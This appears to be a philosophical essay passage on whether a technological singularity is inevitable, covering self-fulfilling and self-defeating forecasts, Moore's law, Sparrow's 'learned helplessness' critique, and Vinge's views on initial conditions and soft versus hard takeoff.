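Fisher and Severini think that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Moore's law is the best-known precedent. Nordmann writes that the computer industry used it as a roadmap and so made it true, at least for some decades.

Gordon Moore simply noticed a trend in 1965. From the early 1990s until 2016, the chip industry published shared roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when. A company that made chip-printing machines could see what its customers would need in five years, and software companies could write programs for computers that did not exist yet. Any firm that missed a date risked losing business to those that met it. When progress became harder, companies spent more on research to stay on schedule.

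When a forecast helps set the odds, the forecaster can't just report them, and two contradictory forecasts can each be correct. Suppose a project has a 70 percent chance of success if investors fund it and a 20 percent chance if they don't, and that investors fund anything they think is more likely than not to succeed. If a trusted forecaster says 70 percent, they invest and the forecast is correct. If she says 20 percent, they don't invest and that forecast is correct too.

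However, belief can affect the outcome only by changing what people do, and people can't do what is physically impossible or what they don't know how to do. If the project were impossible, its chance of success would be zero whatever she said. The engineers also had to work out how to make each smaller transistor, and Moore's law slowed when that became too difficult. Nobody has built a nanofactory, despite decades of confident forecasts.

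Forecasts can also be self-defeating. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, whose views Nordmann discusses, wants an image of the future catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to make them prevent it. He suggests that the prospect of mutual nuclear destruction may have had this effect, turning governments towards arms control. Dupuy thinks that people won't believe in a catastrophe if they see it as one option among several, so the forecaster has to present it as fixed. But if people are fully convinced that it is fixed, they have no reason to try to prevent it.

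An inevitability claim can be true even if the speaker benefits from making it or if believing it does harm. A company may call AI unstoppable because it wants to avoid regulation, and AI may be unstoppable all the same. Similarly, if belief in a coming singularity made everyone reckless or miserable, the singularity might still come. A speaker's motives are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, and harmful effects are a reason to be careful how one states a conclusion.

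If a singularity would come only because investors and governments expected it, the prediction would be self-fulfilling, and the singularity would not be inevitable in the strong sense of coming whatever people chose. A defender of strong inevitability would have to show that investors and governments could not have believed otherwise, or that the singularity would have come without their belief.

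### Helplessness and initial conditions

In remarks that Broderick quoted in 1998, Sandberg called the transcension the most dangerous of his three conceptions of the singularity because it is the most overwhelming. In his view, many discussions end when somebody says that nobody can predict anything beyond it, much as a believer ends an argument by appealing to the will of God. He thought that people who treat it as destiny come to see it as all-powerful and feel helpless.

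He gave no measurements, and fear of superintelligence has also moved people to sign statements and demand laws. But Sparrow (2008), in *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, shows how differently people react to technology and politics. He imagines a bearded man on a talk show who announces a revolution that will feed the poor, heal the planet and put tens of thousands out of work. Nobody has elected his group, ordinary people can't join it, and some may die along the way. When the host objects, the man says the revolution is inevitable. Sparrow built the speech from real claims about nanotechnology or science, and he expects most viewers would want to stop the man.

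Sparrow argues that technology develops because governments and companies plan it, with a fairly small number of people making the decisions. He accepts that rivals who fear losing out are hard to restrain, but says that politics deals with such problems all the time, and calls our passivity "learned helplessness". His comparison with political revolutions is persuasive about consent but less so about control, since revolutions have also swept away governments that tried hard to stop them.

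Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable but didn't think this made people helpless, since *The Coming Technological Singularity* leaves them free to set the initial conditions. Parents are in a similar position, because they can't stop a child from growing up but can greatly influence the adult the child becomes.

People can use this influence only if they have time. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff, in which the change is gradual. A hard takeoff might happen within 100 hours and without obvious warning, and he thought it was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. People would then have to set the initial conditions in advance, without knowing how long they had. AI's share of the work at AI companies has risen over months, which so far looks more like a soft takeoff.
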